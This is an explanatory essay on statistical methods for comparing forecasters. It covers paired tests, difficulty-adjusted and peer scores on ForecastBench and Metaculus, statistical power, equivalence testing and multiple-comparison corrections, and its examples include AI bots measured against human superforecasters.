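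Islam and Mohammed therefore averaged the error differences across customers within each month and ran the test again on the 25 monthly averages, which is the panel test described above. All 19 rivals that had beaten the company's method remained significantly better, so correlation between customers doesn't explain the result. Correlation between months might still make the p-values too small, since the forecasts ran up to six months ahead and there were only 25 averages.

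The paper also used a cluster bootstrap, resampling the customers 2,000 times. The company's method ranked 23rd of 25 in 1,992 of the draws and within one place of that in the other eight. This rules out a few large customers as the cause of its rank. The bootstrap can't show how the method would rank in other months, because every draw used the same months.

Islam and Mohammed point out that statistical significance means little with this much data, so the size of the gap matters more. The best method's average scaled error was 0.81, about a quarter lower than the 1.09 for the company's method.

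### Testing a single round

Many tournaments have only one round, in which many of the questions depend on the same election or pandemic. *Comparing forecasting performance in cross-sections* (Qu, Timmermann and Zhu, 2023) develops a test for this situation. The test depends on a distinction between two hypotheses.

The unconditional hypothesis is that the two forecasters have the same expected loss, averaged over all the shocks that might have happened. The conditional hypothesis is that they have the same expected loss given the shock that did happen. (Giacomini and White's conditional hypothesis is different, since it depends on what was known before the forecast.)

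Suppose each forecast error has two parts. One is a common shock f multiplied by the forecaster's exposure to it on that question, and the other is an independent error of the forecaster's own. Given the shock, the expected difference in average squared error between A and B is

f² × (E_A − E_B) + (V_A − V_B)

A forecaster's expected loss for a given f is Ef² + V, where E is the forecaster's average squared exposure and V is the average variance of the independent errors. Suppose f² averages 1, A has E = 0.5 and V = 0.5, and B has E = 0 and V = 1. Both then have an expected loss of 1 on average, so the unconditional hypothesis is true. But A's expected loss is 0.5 in a quiet period with f = 0 and 2.5 in a crisis with f = 2, while B's is 1 in both. With enough questions, a single round is certain to show a difference, and which forecaster looks better depends on the period.

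Once the shock is fixed, only the independent errors are random. An ordinary paired t-test can therefore test the conditional hypothesis, although a clustered t-test is needed if some groups of questions are still related for other reasons. If the test rejects, the analyst can conclude that A was more accurate in this round by more than luck on individual questions would explain. That doesn't mean A will be more accurate in the next round, which will have a different shock.

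The 80% error rate in the election example applies only to the unconditional hypothesis. If the Republican wins, each policy has an 80% chance of going ahead, so A's forecast of 60% is closer than B's 40%. The conditional hypothesis is therefore false, and the t-test correctly rejects it. But this doesn't show that A is the better forecaster, because that is a claim about the unconditional hypothesis.

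A single round can test the unconditional hypothesis only if the shock cancels out of the comparison. In the formula above, this happens when both forecasters are equally exposed to the shock (E_A = E_B). Simulations in Qu and colleagues' panel paper are consistent with this. The single-round test had about the right error rate when there were no common shocks or when the same shocks entered both forecasters' errors equally, but it rejected too often when each forecaster's errors had their own common shocks.

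As the previous section showed, for yes-or-no questions and the Brier score, the shock cancels out if neither forecaster leans further than the other towards one of its outcomes. An analyst can check this before any results are in. They name a plausible shock, such as a Republican victory, reword the questions so that it makes "yes" more likely on all of them, and then average A's probability minus B's. In the election example the average is 20 points, so the round can't support a claim about general skill. An average near zero is reassuring if the shock affects all the questions about equally, but the check covers only the shocks the analyst thought of.

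Qu and colleagues ran the single-round test separately for each year of their inflation data. In current-year forecasts, the IMF was significantly more accurate than Consensus Economics in five or six of the 30 years, and Consensus Economics was never significantly more accurate. Thirty tests at the 5% level would produce one or two significant results by chance, equally likely to favour either forecaster. A significant result in a single year supports a claim only about that year.

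## What if the forecasters answered different questions?

Every test so far subtracts one forecaster's loss from another's on the same question. This isn't possible on many leaderboards, because people on forecasting platforms choose which questions to answer, and a new AI model can't forecast last year's events. The organisers have only an average loss for each entrant, and the averages come from different questions.

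Suppose a platform has easy questions, where the true probability is 10%, and hard ones, where it is 50%. Forecaster A always gives the true probability, and Forecaster B always gives one that is ten percentage points too high.

| | Expected loss, easy | Expected loss, hard | Questions answered | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0.25 | 20 easy, 80 hard | 0.218 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.26 | 80 easy, 20 hard | 0.132 |

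A is better on both kinds of question, but B has a much better average. Adding more questions of each kind in the same proportions would only make the wrong conclusion, that B is better, look more certain.

Forecasters can improve their average score by choosing which questions to answer. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that someone with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly. For example, a forecaster with an average of 0.09 should answer only questions with probabilities below 10% or above 90%.

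The mix of questions matters so much because scores vary far more between questions than between forecasters. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, ran 12 versions of an AI forecasting agent five times on each of 400 questions. Differences between questions accounted for 62.2% of the variance in scores, and differences between versions accounted for 2.7%. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) reports shares of 85.2% and 0.5%, though the second figure is imprecise because the study tested only seven models.

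### Using only the shared questions

The simplest repair is to throw away every question that only one of the two forecasters answered. Murphy did this when comparing an agent called BLF with three rivals on questions from ForecastBench. The scores use the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

100 × (1 − √average Brier score)

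Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 50. (The index isn't strictly proper, as the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, accepted after a reader's correction.)

BLF scored 73.3 across two sets of questions, one from October 2025 and one from November. Grok 4.20 answered only the October set and scored 70.5. BLF scored 71.9 on that set, so half of the 2.8-point gap came from the choice of questions. The remaining 1.4-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.51).

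Another rival, Foresight-32B, answered only the November set, so it shares no questions with Grok. The two can still be compared through a third forecaster that answered both sets. The three candidates are BLF, a system called Cassi, and a baseline that uses market prices where they exist and historical frequencies elsewhere.

| Third forecaster | Grok's lead over it, October | Foresight's lead over it, November | Implied lead of Grok over Foresight |
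|---|---|---|---|
| BLF | −1.4 | −5.6 | 4.2 |
| Cassi | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| Baseline | +1.4 | −1.5 | 2.9 |

The three answers disagree because the change of questions didn't shift everyone's score equally. From October to November, BLF gained 3.0 points, the baseline gained 1.8 and Cassi lost 0.2. Some of the difference between these shifts is probably luck, since each set had only 200 questions. But most of the repairs below assume that the shifts are equal.

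### Peer scores

A peer score compares a forecaster with the other people or systems that answered the same question. If a forecaster gave probability p to what happened, and the others gave it q₁, q₂ and so on, Metaculus's version is

100 × (ln p − average of ln q)

The Brier version subtracts the other forecasters' average Brier score from the forecaster's own. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses a similar method but subtracts the average Brier score of all the systems that answered.

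To see what this achieves, write forecaster i's loss on question j as

loss = μ + αᵢ + γⱼ + noise

Here μ is the overall average, αᵢ is the forecaster's effect (lower is better) and γⱼ is the difficulty of the question. γⱼ is the same for every forecaster, which is the assumption of equal shifts. In a peer score μ and γⱼ cancel, which leaves αᵢ minus the average α of the others who answered. So the score doesn't depend on how hard the questions were, but it does depend on who else answered them. A middling forecaster will look poor on questions that attract experts and good on questions that attract novices.

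Difficulty also changes while a question is open, because later forecasters have more news. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) therefore compares each forecast with the median of the 11 preceding forecasts from different people.

Some researchers also divide by the standard deviation of the scores on each question, as *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) does. This can greatly exaggerate small differences when forecasts cluster. Suppose three people say 4%, 5% and 6%, a fourth says 10%, and the event doesn't happen. The fourth person's loss is only 0.007 above the others' average, but that is nine times the standard deviation of the others' losses. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) found such outliers and capped the final scores at three standard deviations from the mean.

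### One effect per question and one per forecaster

A regression can estimate the α's and γ's together, so that it allows for the strength of the opposition. Murphy describes a simple way to fit it. Start with every forecaster's effect at zero, then repeat two steps until the numbers settle:

1. Set each question's effect to the average of (loss − μ − αᵢ) over the forecasters who answered it.
2. Set each forecaster's effect to the average of (loss − μ − γⱼ) over the questions they answered.

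After each round, the analyst shifts the effects so that both sets average zero. If every forecaster answers every question, the result is the same as ranking by plain averages. Otherwise, two forecasters can be compared only if a chain of shared questions connects them, perhaps through several other forecasters. Each link adds error, so long chains give imprecise comparisons.

In the example at the start of this section, the assumption of equal shifts holds exactly, because a hard question adds 0.16 to both forecasters' expected losses. It fails for a third forecaster, C, who answers 50% to everything and loses 0.25 every time. C is 0.16 worse than A on easy questions and as good as A on hard ones. If C answers only hard questions, a difficulty adjustment based on A's losses will rank C equal to a perfect forecaster.

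*An IRT forecasting model* relaxes the assumption by using item response theory from educational testing. It estimates each question's difficulty and its discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates strong forecasters from weak ones. Adding discrimination is roughly like multiplying αᵢ in the regression by a number specific to the question, and it requires estimating another parameter for every question.

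An easier precaution is to sort the questions into tiers of difficulty and check whether the gap between two forecasters is similar in each. *Evolving with Open Worlds* measures difficulty by how evenly the systems' average forecast is spread across the possible answers. This measure doesn't use outcomes, so an unlikely result can't cause an easy question to be classed as hard.

### The market's error as the measure of difficulty

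When a question comes from a prediction market, the market's own squared error can stand in for difficulty. With a forecast f, a market price m and an outcome o, the adjusted loss is

(f − o)² − (m − o)² + C

where C is the market's average squared error over the whole pool of questions. Suppose the market gives an event 10%, a forecaster gives it 20%, and it happens. Their losses are 0.81 and 0.64, so the forecaster gets −0.17 + C.

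Apart from the constant, this is the loss differential of the Diebold–Mariano test, with the market as the second forecaster. Much of the luck in the outcome cancels, as in any paired comparison. To compare two forecasters who answered separate questions, an analyst subtracts one's average adjusted loss from the other's. If the two sets of questions are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

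Here the assumption of equal shifts means that a forecaster's expected edge over the market is the same on hard questions as on easy ones. Dominus checked this on 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts and found that when the market's error rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's loss rises by only 0.067. This could happen without any special insight on hard questions, because a forecaster who stays closer to 50% than the market loses less when the market is badly wrong and more when it is right.

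Dominus's second check avoids this problem by sorting questions by market price instead of outcome. The average forecaster did best relative to the market on questions priced close to 50%. The difference between the extreme groups was 0.035, or 0.013 among the 90 entrants that weren't significantly worse than the market. So an entrant whose questions happen to be the uncertain ones gets a better score than it deserves.

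### How ForecastBench ranks its entrants

ForecastBench releases 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions every two weeks. At first everyone forecast the same questions, so plain Brier scores were enough. That overlap disappeared as new models replaced old ones. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which replaced the plain one.

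The method uses the regression with question and forecaster effects for dataset questions, which have no market. For market questions, the tournament leaderboard, which allows search, tools and any other aid, uses the market's error on the day the forecasts are due as its adjustment. The baseline leaderboard, which is for models without tools or market prices, uses the regression for market questions too. The institute told Dominus that the market price is the right reference for entrants who can look things up, but that baseline models are handicapped because they can't. It plans to retire the baseline leaderboard.

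The two adjustments also differ in stability. Over five days in August 2026, Dominus found that none of the 2,987 market-question effects changed on the tournament board, while all of them changed on the baseline board. A regression re-estimates every question's difficulty when new results arrive, so other entrants' results can change an entrant's score.

The regression treats each forecaster's skill as constant, which is doubtful for a model whose training data is increasingly out of date. The model's growing losses would make recent questions look harder than they are. One year after a model's training data ends, ForecastBench therefore stops using that model to estimate question difficulty. It also waits 50 days before adding a new model to the leaderboard.

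The final step averages the adjusted losses for market and dataset questions with equal weight, then converts the result to the Brier Index.

The institute tested its method in simulations, where the true order of the forecasters is known. Dominus gives the rank correlations between the true order and the order under each of four scores. The last column converts these correlations into the typical (root mean square) distance between a forecaster's estimated and true rank among 100 forecasters.

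| Score | Rank correlation with the truth | Typical error in a field of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 | 12 places |
| Peer score | 0.81 | 18 places |
| Absolute Brier skill score (relative to a reference forecast) | 0.78 | 19 places |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 | 24 places |

The adjustment halves the typical error to 12 places, but that is still far too large to tell who is first and who is third.

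### Comparing new systems with people who forecast in 2024

The hardest comparison on ForecastBench is between recent AI systems and superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Thirty-nine of them answered ForecastBench questions in July 2024, and none has done so since. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so the comparison is "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

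That chain of models matters for dataset questions. On the tournament board's market questions, the market links newer systems to the superforecasters, so the adjustment is fair only if market prices are as accurate now as they were in 2024. If prices have become more accurate, the adjustment underrates newer systems, because they are compared with more accurate prices than the superforecasters were, and if prices have become less accurate, it overrates them.

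The small number of resolved superforecaster questions also limits precision. By August 2026 only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, while some AI entrants had answered about 3,000. More AI forecasts shrink only one of the two terms in the standard error, because the other depends on the 57 questions. The mix of those questions seems to matter less. Dominus estimates that correcting for it would improve the superforecasters' adjusted loss by only 0.0006.

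Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, objects that the comparison between AI models and superforecasters is extrapolated and not head-to-head. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the comparison, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes the point. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, says that the extrapolation "grows less reliable over time" and that a new superforecaster round will take place in autumn 2026. No results from that round seem to have appeared by early December.

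### An index that fell while the forecasts stayed the same

The superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their performance against the market hadn't changed. Dominus traced the fall to C, the market's average error over all resolved questions, which rose by 37% as harder questions were added.

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
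|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' loss minus the market's | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Market's average error, C | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Adjusted loss | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index for submitting the market price | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The superforecasters' lead over the market also shrank, from 4.0 index points to 3.3. This happened because the index uses a square root, which turns the same difference in loss into fewer points when both losses are larger.

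All entrants get the same C, so its drift doesn't affect their order on any one day, but it does distort comparisons between dates. The best AI score on market questions was 75.8 in April and 76.6 in August, which looks like almost no progress. With C held at its April value, the August score would have been about 81.5. The loss relative to the market is a better measure of progress because it doesn't drift.

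### Missing answers

Even when everyone receives the same questions, some answers will be missing, and the organisers have to decide what a missing answer is worth.

*ForecastBench* originally replaced missing forecasts with the crowd's forecast on market questions and with 50% on dataset questions. The paper acknowledged that using the crowd's forecast might seem too generous, but defended it as a way to avoid rewarding entrants for copying prices from market websites. With a market-based adjustment, this rule would give every skipped market question the market's score. Most entrants do worse than the market, so they would gain by skipping these questions.

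ForecastBench now scores unanswered questions as 50% forecasts and requires answers to at least 95% of the questions. Filling in 50% removes the incentive to skip, because a forecaster who knows the true probability p expects a loss of p(1 − p), which is never above the 0.25 loss from a 50% forecast. But the score then mixes accuracy with how reliably an entrant answers. If an entrant that would otherwise have an average loss of 0.08 misses a random 5% of questions, its average rises by about 0.0085, which is half of the superforecasters' lead over the market.

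When more answers are missing, the comparison can depend mainly on the values filled in for them. Murphy tested whether BLF benefits from keeping a running summary of its evidence, and early experiments with the model Kimi K2.5 showed large gains. However, the model submitted forecasts on only 6.2% of market questions without the summary, compared with 82.4% with it. Failed runs without the summary were counted as forecasts of 50%, while failed runs with it kept their latest estimate. Murphy left the results out because they didn't separate better forecasting from better recovery from failure.

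In the US government's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, people could join a question late. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) explains that the organisers gave latecomers the median score for each day they had missed. This neither helps nor hurts a typical forecaster, but it rewards a weak one for waiting.

Another common rule is to require a minimum number of answers. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, for instance, requires forecasts on at least ten questions for some of its analyses. This excludes forecasters who were lucky on two or three questions, but a forecaster can still pick ten easy ones.

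Tournaments can also rank forecasters by total score instead of average score. With peer scores, a skipped question adds zero, the same as matching the other forecasters, so the best strategy is to answer every question on which one expects to beat them. But a total depends on the number of answers as well as their accuracy, so 100 answers at an average of +5 beat 50 answers at an average of +8. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows the Metaculus Cup leaderboard of 20 August 2026, where a bot called laertes led with 661 points and a person was second with 621. A reader can't tell from the points alone whether laertes forecast more accurately or answered more questions.

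An analyst can still run a paired test on total scores by entering zero for each skipped question. This covers every question in the tournament, but it tests whether the two entrants collect points at the same rate. Two equally accurate forecasters won't do so if one answers twice as many questions as the other.

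## How small a gap can be detected, and when are two forecasters shown to be equal?

In Metaculus's spring 2026 season, a team of professionals beat a team of the top ten bots by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, but the gap was not statistically significant. Metaculus warns in the official report, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), that the result "should not be confused with a tie", although the title suggests a near-tie. The contest had little power, and a test on 99 questions would probably have missed a true gap of 1.25 points.

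### How many questions does a contest need?

Suppose the true gap is δ. The observed gap varies around δ from one contest to the next, with standard error SE, and the test calls it significant if it is more than 1.96 SE from zero. For that to happen in 80% of contests, which is the usual target, δ has to be another 0.84 SE beyond the threshold. So the smallest gap the contest can reliably detect is

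δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.80 × SE

If the loss differentials have a standard deviation of s and the design effect is D, the standard error over n questions is s√(D/n). Solving for n gives

n = 7.84 × D × s² / δ²

Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of questions.

The 95% interval for the bots' score in the spring season ran from −4.87 to 2.37. With 99 questions, the interval extends 1.98 standard errors each way, or 3.62 points, so the standard error was 1.82 points. Multiplying by √99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points per question.

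| True gap (points) | Independent questions needed | Questions needed with a design effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | about 1,650 | about 3,300 |
| 3 | about 290 | about 570 |
| 5 | about 100 | about 210 |

Collecting 1,650 questions would take more than five years at 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, and the same bots would no longer be running by then. With 99 questions, the test had about a 10% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points. It could reliably detect only gaps of at least 5.1 points, or at least 7.2 points if the design effect was 2.

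Miller uses the same formula for AI benchmarks, but splits s² into the variation between questions and the noise in each model's answers. The noise shrinks when the models answer each question several times. In Miller's example, detecting a gap of three percentage points takes 969 questions, so Miller advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The 969 figure depends on the mistake noted earlier about how much pairing helps, and correcting it lowers the figure to about 730. But the example also assumes that the models' answers contain no noise. If each model answers once and is either right or wrong, and difficulty is evenly spread, the corrected formula requires about 3,600 questions.

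### How often does the worse forecaster win?

In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, Metaculus researcher Nikos Bosse simulated contests between a perfect forecaster and several worse ones. Each of the 1,000 simulations had 1,000 independent yes-or-no questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The perfect forecaster stated the true probability. The others converted it to log odds, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1, and converted it back. Bosse added the noise to log odds because moving from 94.5% to 99.5% is a much bigger change of opinion than moving from 50% to 55%. He then compared the forecasters' logarithmic losses with paired t-tests on different numbers of questions.

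With 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and the forecaster with half as much noise beat it about 24% of the time. With 100 questions, the t-test detected even a fairly large difference in fewer than half of the simulations. By the formula above, detecting the perfect forecaster's advantage with 80% power requires a little over 200 questions against the noisiest forecaster and about 800 against the one with half as much noise.

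Two other papers find similar odds with different models. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, assumes that every question is a coin flip and that a forecaster is always ten percentage points off. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulates 100 questions with true probabilities from 5% to 95%, and forecasters who are off by a fixed amount in a random direction.

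| Source | Better forecaster's typical error | Worse forecaster's typical error | Questions | Worse forecaster comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosse | 0 | 12.5 points | 50 | 8% |
| Bosse | 0 | 6.5 points | 50 | 24% |
| MacKay | 0 | 10 points | 100 | 16% |
| MacKay | 0 | 10 points | 400 | 2% |
| Aldous | 10 points | 15 points | 100 | 22% |
| Aldous | 10 points | 20 points | 100 | 8% |

The better forecaster is much more likely to win a contest than to win it by a statistically significant margin. In MacKay's example, the perfect forecaster comes out ahead in 84% of 100-question contests, but the difference would be significant on a t-test in only about 17% of them. Raising that 17% to 80% would take nearly 800 questions per contest.

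MacKay also gives a limit that organisers can use before any results are in. If the outcomes are independent and two forecasters typically disagree by r, luck in the outcomes gives the gap between their average Brier scores a standard deviation of at most r/√n. For forecasters who disagree by ten percentage points over 100 questions, this limit is 0.01, so a gap below 0.02 is weak evidence. MacKay won a 2010 World Cup forecasting contest at the University of York by 0.002 over 64 matches, ahead of a runner-up who had been copying bookmakers' odds, and concludes that the win was probably luck.

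### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

After its season in the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus announced that its professionals had done better than the top bot, "but not with statistical significance". One reader commented that they had first taken this to mean that bots were almost as good as the professionals. They realized on a slower reading that it didn't mean this, since the same could have been said of a contest with a single question.

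The interval around the professionals' 8.9-point lead, from −1 to 18.8, implies a standard error of about 5 points, so the test had 80% power only for gaps of 14 points or more. If the true gap had been 8.9 points, the test would have failed to detect it more than half the time. That is a large gap, about as far as someone who always answers 50% on coin-flip questions would lead someone who answers 30% or 70% at random.

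People still infer that two forecasters are equal when a test fails to distinguish them. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, and de Neufville explained parity as being "statistically indistinguishable". But any two forecasters are statistically indistinguishable if the sample is small enough.

### How to show that two forecasters are equal

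No contest can show that a gap is exactly zero, but it can show that the gap is smaller than some margin. The method is called an equivalence test, or two one-sided tests. *Automatic Passenger Counting* (2018), which applies it to devices that count passengers, traces it to biostatistics and the work of Donald Schuirmann in 1987. An ordinary test assumes that the forecasters are equal until the data show otherwise, whereas an equivalence test assumes that they differ by at least the margin. For bots and professionals it works as follows:

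1. Choose a margin M, so that any gap smaller than M is too small to matter.
2. Test the hypothesis that the bots are worse by M or more.
3. Test the hypothesis that the bots are better by M or more.
4. Call the two teams equivalent only if both tests reject at the 5% level.

The quick way to do this is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −M and +M. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on one side.

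For spring 2026, the 90% interval runs from −4.28 to 1.78.

| Margin | p-value for "bots worse by M or more" | p-value for "bots better by M or more" | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.17 | 0.01 | Not shown |
| 5 points | 0.02 | below 0.001 | Yes |

So the season shows that the teams were within five points of each other, but not that they were within three. Even the five-point result depends on the 99 questions being independent. With a design effect of 2, the interval widens to between −5.5 and 3.0, so the five-point test fails. It fails at any design effect above about 1.5, which with 99 questions takes an average correlation of only 0.006 between the differentials. An analyst who ignores correlation will therefore declare forecasters different too often with an ordinary test, and will also declare them equal too often with an equivalence test.

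A smaller observed gap isn't always better evidence of equality. The summer 2026 gap was only 0.26 points. Together with the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports, that gap implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, much larger than in spring, and a 90% interval from about −5.5 to 5.0. Because the interval extends below −5, the summer season fails the five-point test that the spring season passed.

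Showing equivalence also takes many questions. With the spring season's spread and a margin of three points, 80% power requires about 310 independent questions if the true gap is zero. If the true gap is 1.25 points, it requires about 670, because the gap is closer to the margin.

### Who should choose the margin?

Any two forecasters count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough, so the choice of margin can settle the result. *Automatic Passenger Counting* distinguishes the user's risk of accepting a device that isn't accurate enough from the manufacturer's risk of having a good device rejected. A manufacturer would like a wide margin. So would a company that wants to claim its AI matches human experts, while a company that sells human forecasts would like a narrow one. The people who will rely on the forecasts should choose the margin, since they will be the ones harmed if the "equivalent"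 forecaster turns out to be worse. They need to choose it before the results are known, for the same reason that organisers need to choose the score in advance.

Some researchers use a fixed rule instead. *Efficient Transformer-Inspired Variants of Physics-Informed Deep Operator Networks* (2025), which compares neural networks for solving physics equations, sets the margin at a fifth of the baseline model's smallest error, by analogy with a 20% rule in drug testing. The paper argues that this is more objective than picking a number. The rule would work badly for probability forecasts, because much of a good forecaster's loss comes from chance in the outcomes. If every event has a true probability of 80%, a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.16, so the margin would be 0.032. A forecaster who always says 97% has an expected score only 0.029 worse and would count as equivalent.

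It seems better to start from the size of error that matters. On coin-flip questions, these are the average leads of a perfect forecaster, in head-to-head points, over a forecaster who misses by a fixed amount:

| Error on every question | Perfect forecaster's lead |
|---|---|
| 8 percentage points | 1.3 |
| 10 percentage points | 2.0 |
| 12 percentage points | 3.0 |
| 15 percentage points | 4.7 |

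Bosse argued that being consistently off by ten percentage points matters, in reply to a reader of the essay who suggested that a difference between two forecasters may not be worth caring about if 100 questions can't detect it. Anyone who agrees with Bosse should use a margin of no more than two points, which takes at least 700 questions with the spring season's spread. A five-point margin also looks too generous because the professionals ranked first and ninth on the 99 spring questions had average peer scores only 4.7 points apart.

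### Significant gaps in small contests are usually too big

With a standard error of 1.82 points, a gap has to reach 3.6 points to be significant. If the true gap is 1.25 points, every significant result will be at least 2.9 times the true gap. The average over all contests is still correct, but anyone who looks only at the significant ones sees the contests in which luck exaggerated the gap most.

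| Questions | Power | Average size of a significant gap | Significant gaps that favour the wrong team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 10% | 4.5 points | 4% |
| 400 | 28% | 2.3 points | 0.1% |
| 1,650 | 80% | 1.4 points | almost none |

(The true gap is 1.25 points in every row.)

In Metaculus's first season, in the third quarter of 2024, the professionals led by 11.3 points. Metaculus gives an interval from 0.7 to 21.8, so a lead much below 11 points would not have been significant. If the true gap had been five points, any significant lead for the professionals would have been at least twice the true gap. The first season alone could not show whether the estimate was much too high. It probably was not, because the professionals led by even more in two of the next three seasons.

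The best protection is to publish every comparison with its interval, whether or not the result is significant, and to calculate power from a gap chosen in advance. Using the observed gap instead makes a test that found a large gap by luck look well powered.

### Getting more power from the same effort

Questions on which forecasters nearly agree do little to show which one is better. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves forecasters little to disagree about. If two forecasters agree almost exactly on half of the questions, comparing them takes about twice as many questions in total.

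Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability and the other's log odds are always off by 0.5. On coin-flip questions, the second forecaster says 38% or 62%, and detecting the gap with 80% power takes about 500 questions. On questions with a true probability of 3%, the second forecaster says about 2% or 5%, and the same power takes more than 4,000 questions. Organisers can therefore use far fewer questions if they choose uncertain ones, provided they choose before the outcomes are known. The result then applies to uncertain questions, and the gap on easy ones may be different.

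Giving both forecasters the same questions also helps, for the reasons given in the first section. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compares two forecasting platforms on 64 questions that both had asked. The average Brier scores were 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold, and a paired test found the difference significant. If each platform's losses had a standard deviation of, say, 0.15, the same gap on two separate sets of 64 questions would have been less than one standard error. (The analyst worked for Metaculus and did not choose the questions at random.)

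Adding questions from the same period helps less if they share a common shock. As shown earlier, a correlation of 0.05 between every pair of differentials limits one season to the equivalent of 20 independent questions. At the spring season's spread, a single season could not reliably detect a gap below about 11 points, however many questions the organisers asked. Ten seasons of 100 questions each, with a separate shock in each season, could detect a gap of about four points. This works only if the forecasters stay the same for all ten seasons, which is reasonable to assume for a fixed statistical model but not for a team of the season's best bots.

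## What changes when many entrants are ranked at once?

Every calculation so far has compared two forecasters whom the analyst picked in advance. Readers of a leaderboard usually look at the entrant in first place, which they pick because of its score. An ordinary p-value or confidence interval doesn't account for this selection.

### How far ahead luck can put the leader

Suppose 100 equally skilled bots enter a tournament. Each bot's average score has a standard error of 2 points due to luck, which is independent across bots. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the luckiest bot will typically score about 5 points above the field average, and the unluckiest about 5 points below it.

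The gap between first place and last place will be about 10 points. The standard error of a gap between two bots is 2 × √2 = 2.8 points, so the usual test gives a t-value of about 3.5 and a p-value of 0.0004, even though the two bots are equally good.

| Equally skilled entrants | Leader's average apparent lead over the field average, in standard errors | Chance that at least one entrant is more than 1.96 standard errors above its true level |
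|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 22% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 72% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | nearly 100% |

Scores spread out less when the entrants' luck is correlated. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for AI models that give similar forecasts, the leader of 100 entrants is on average only 0.8 standard errors ahead of the field average.

Selection also exaggerates the lead of a winner that really is good. Suppose the bots' true skill varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and luck still varies with a standard deviation of 2. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 points, and the winner leads the field average by about 6.3 points. Skill accounts for 1.5²/2.5², or 36%, of the variance in the scores. If skill and luck are both normally distributed, skill also accounts for 36% of the winner's lead,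 so we should expect the winner to lead by about 2.3 points on new questions. The most skilled of the 100 bots has a true lead of about 3.8 points, so the winner is often a different bot.

With four times as many questions, the standard error would fall to 1 point. The winner would then lead by about 4.5 points, of which 3.1 would be skill.

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, calls the general problem data snooping, or using the same data more than once to choose or test a model. The simplest solution is to test the winner again on new questions. All the earlier tests then apply, because the retest is a single comparison chosen in advance. When new questions aren't available, the analyst needs a method that accounts for how the winner was selected.

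### Five methods for many entrants

The right method depends on what the reader wants to know.

| Method | What it can establish | How it handles correlated entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Check | Whether any entrant is better than a benchmark | Estimates the correlation by resampling |
| Test of superior predictive ability | The same, with less interference from bad entrants | Estimates the correlation by resampling |
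| Model confidence set | Which entrants could be the best | Estimates the correlation by resampling |
| Benjamini–Hochberg procedure | Which of many differences are real, with a few mistakes allowed | Works if the tests are independent or positively correlated in a suitable way |
| Confidence interval for a rank | Which places an entrant could truly hold | Estimates the correlation by resampling |

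#### White's Reality Check

The Reality Check needs a benchmark, such as the market price or last year's best model. Its null hypothesis is that no entrant has a lower expected loss than the benchmark. The lecture slides *AFE Week 4 handout* give the steps, which for a forecasting contest are as follows:

1. For each entrant, calculate its lead, which is the average of the benchmark's loss minus the entrant's loss. Record the largest lead.
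2. Draw a bootstrap sample of questions, keeping all the entrants' results on each question together.
3. Calculate each entrant's lead in the bootstrap sample and subtract its lead in the real data. Record the largest result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of these results that are larger than the real lead from step 1.

The subtraction in step 3 makes every entrant exactly as good as the benchmark in the artificial contests, so the results show how large the best lead would be from luck alone.

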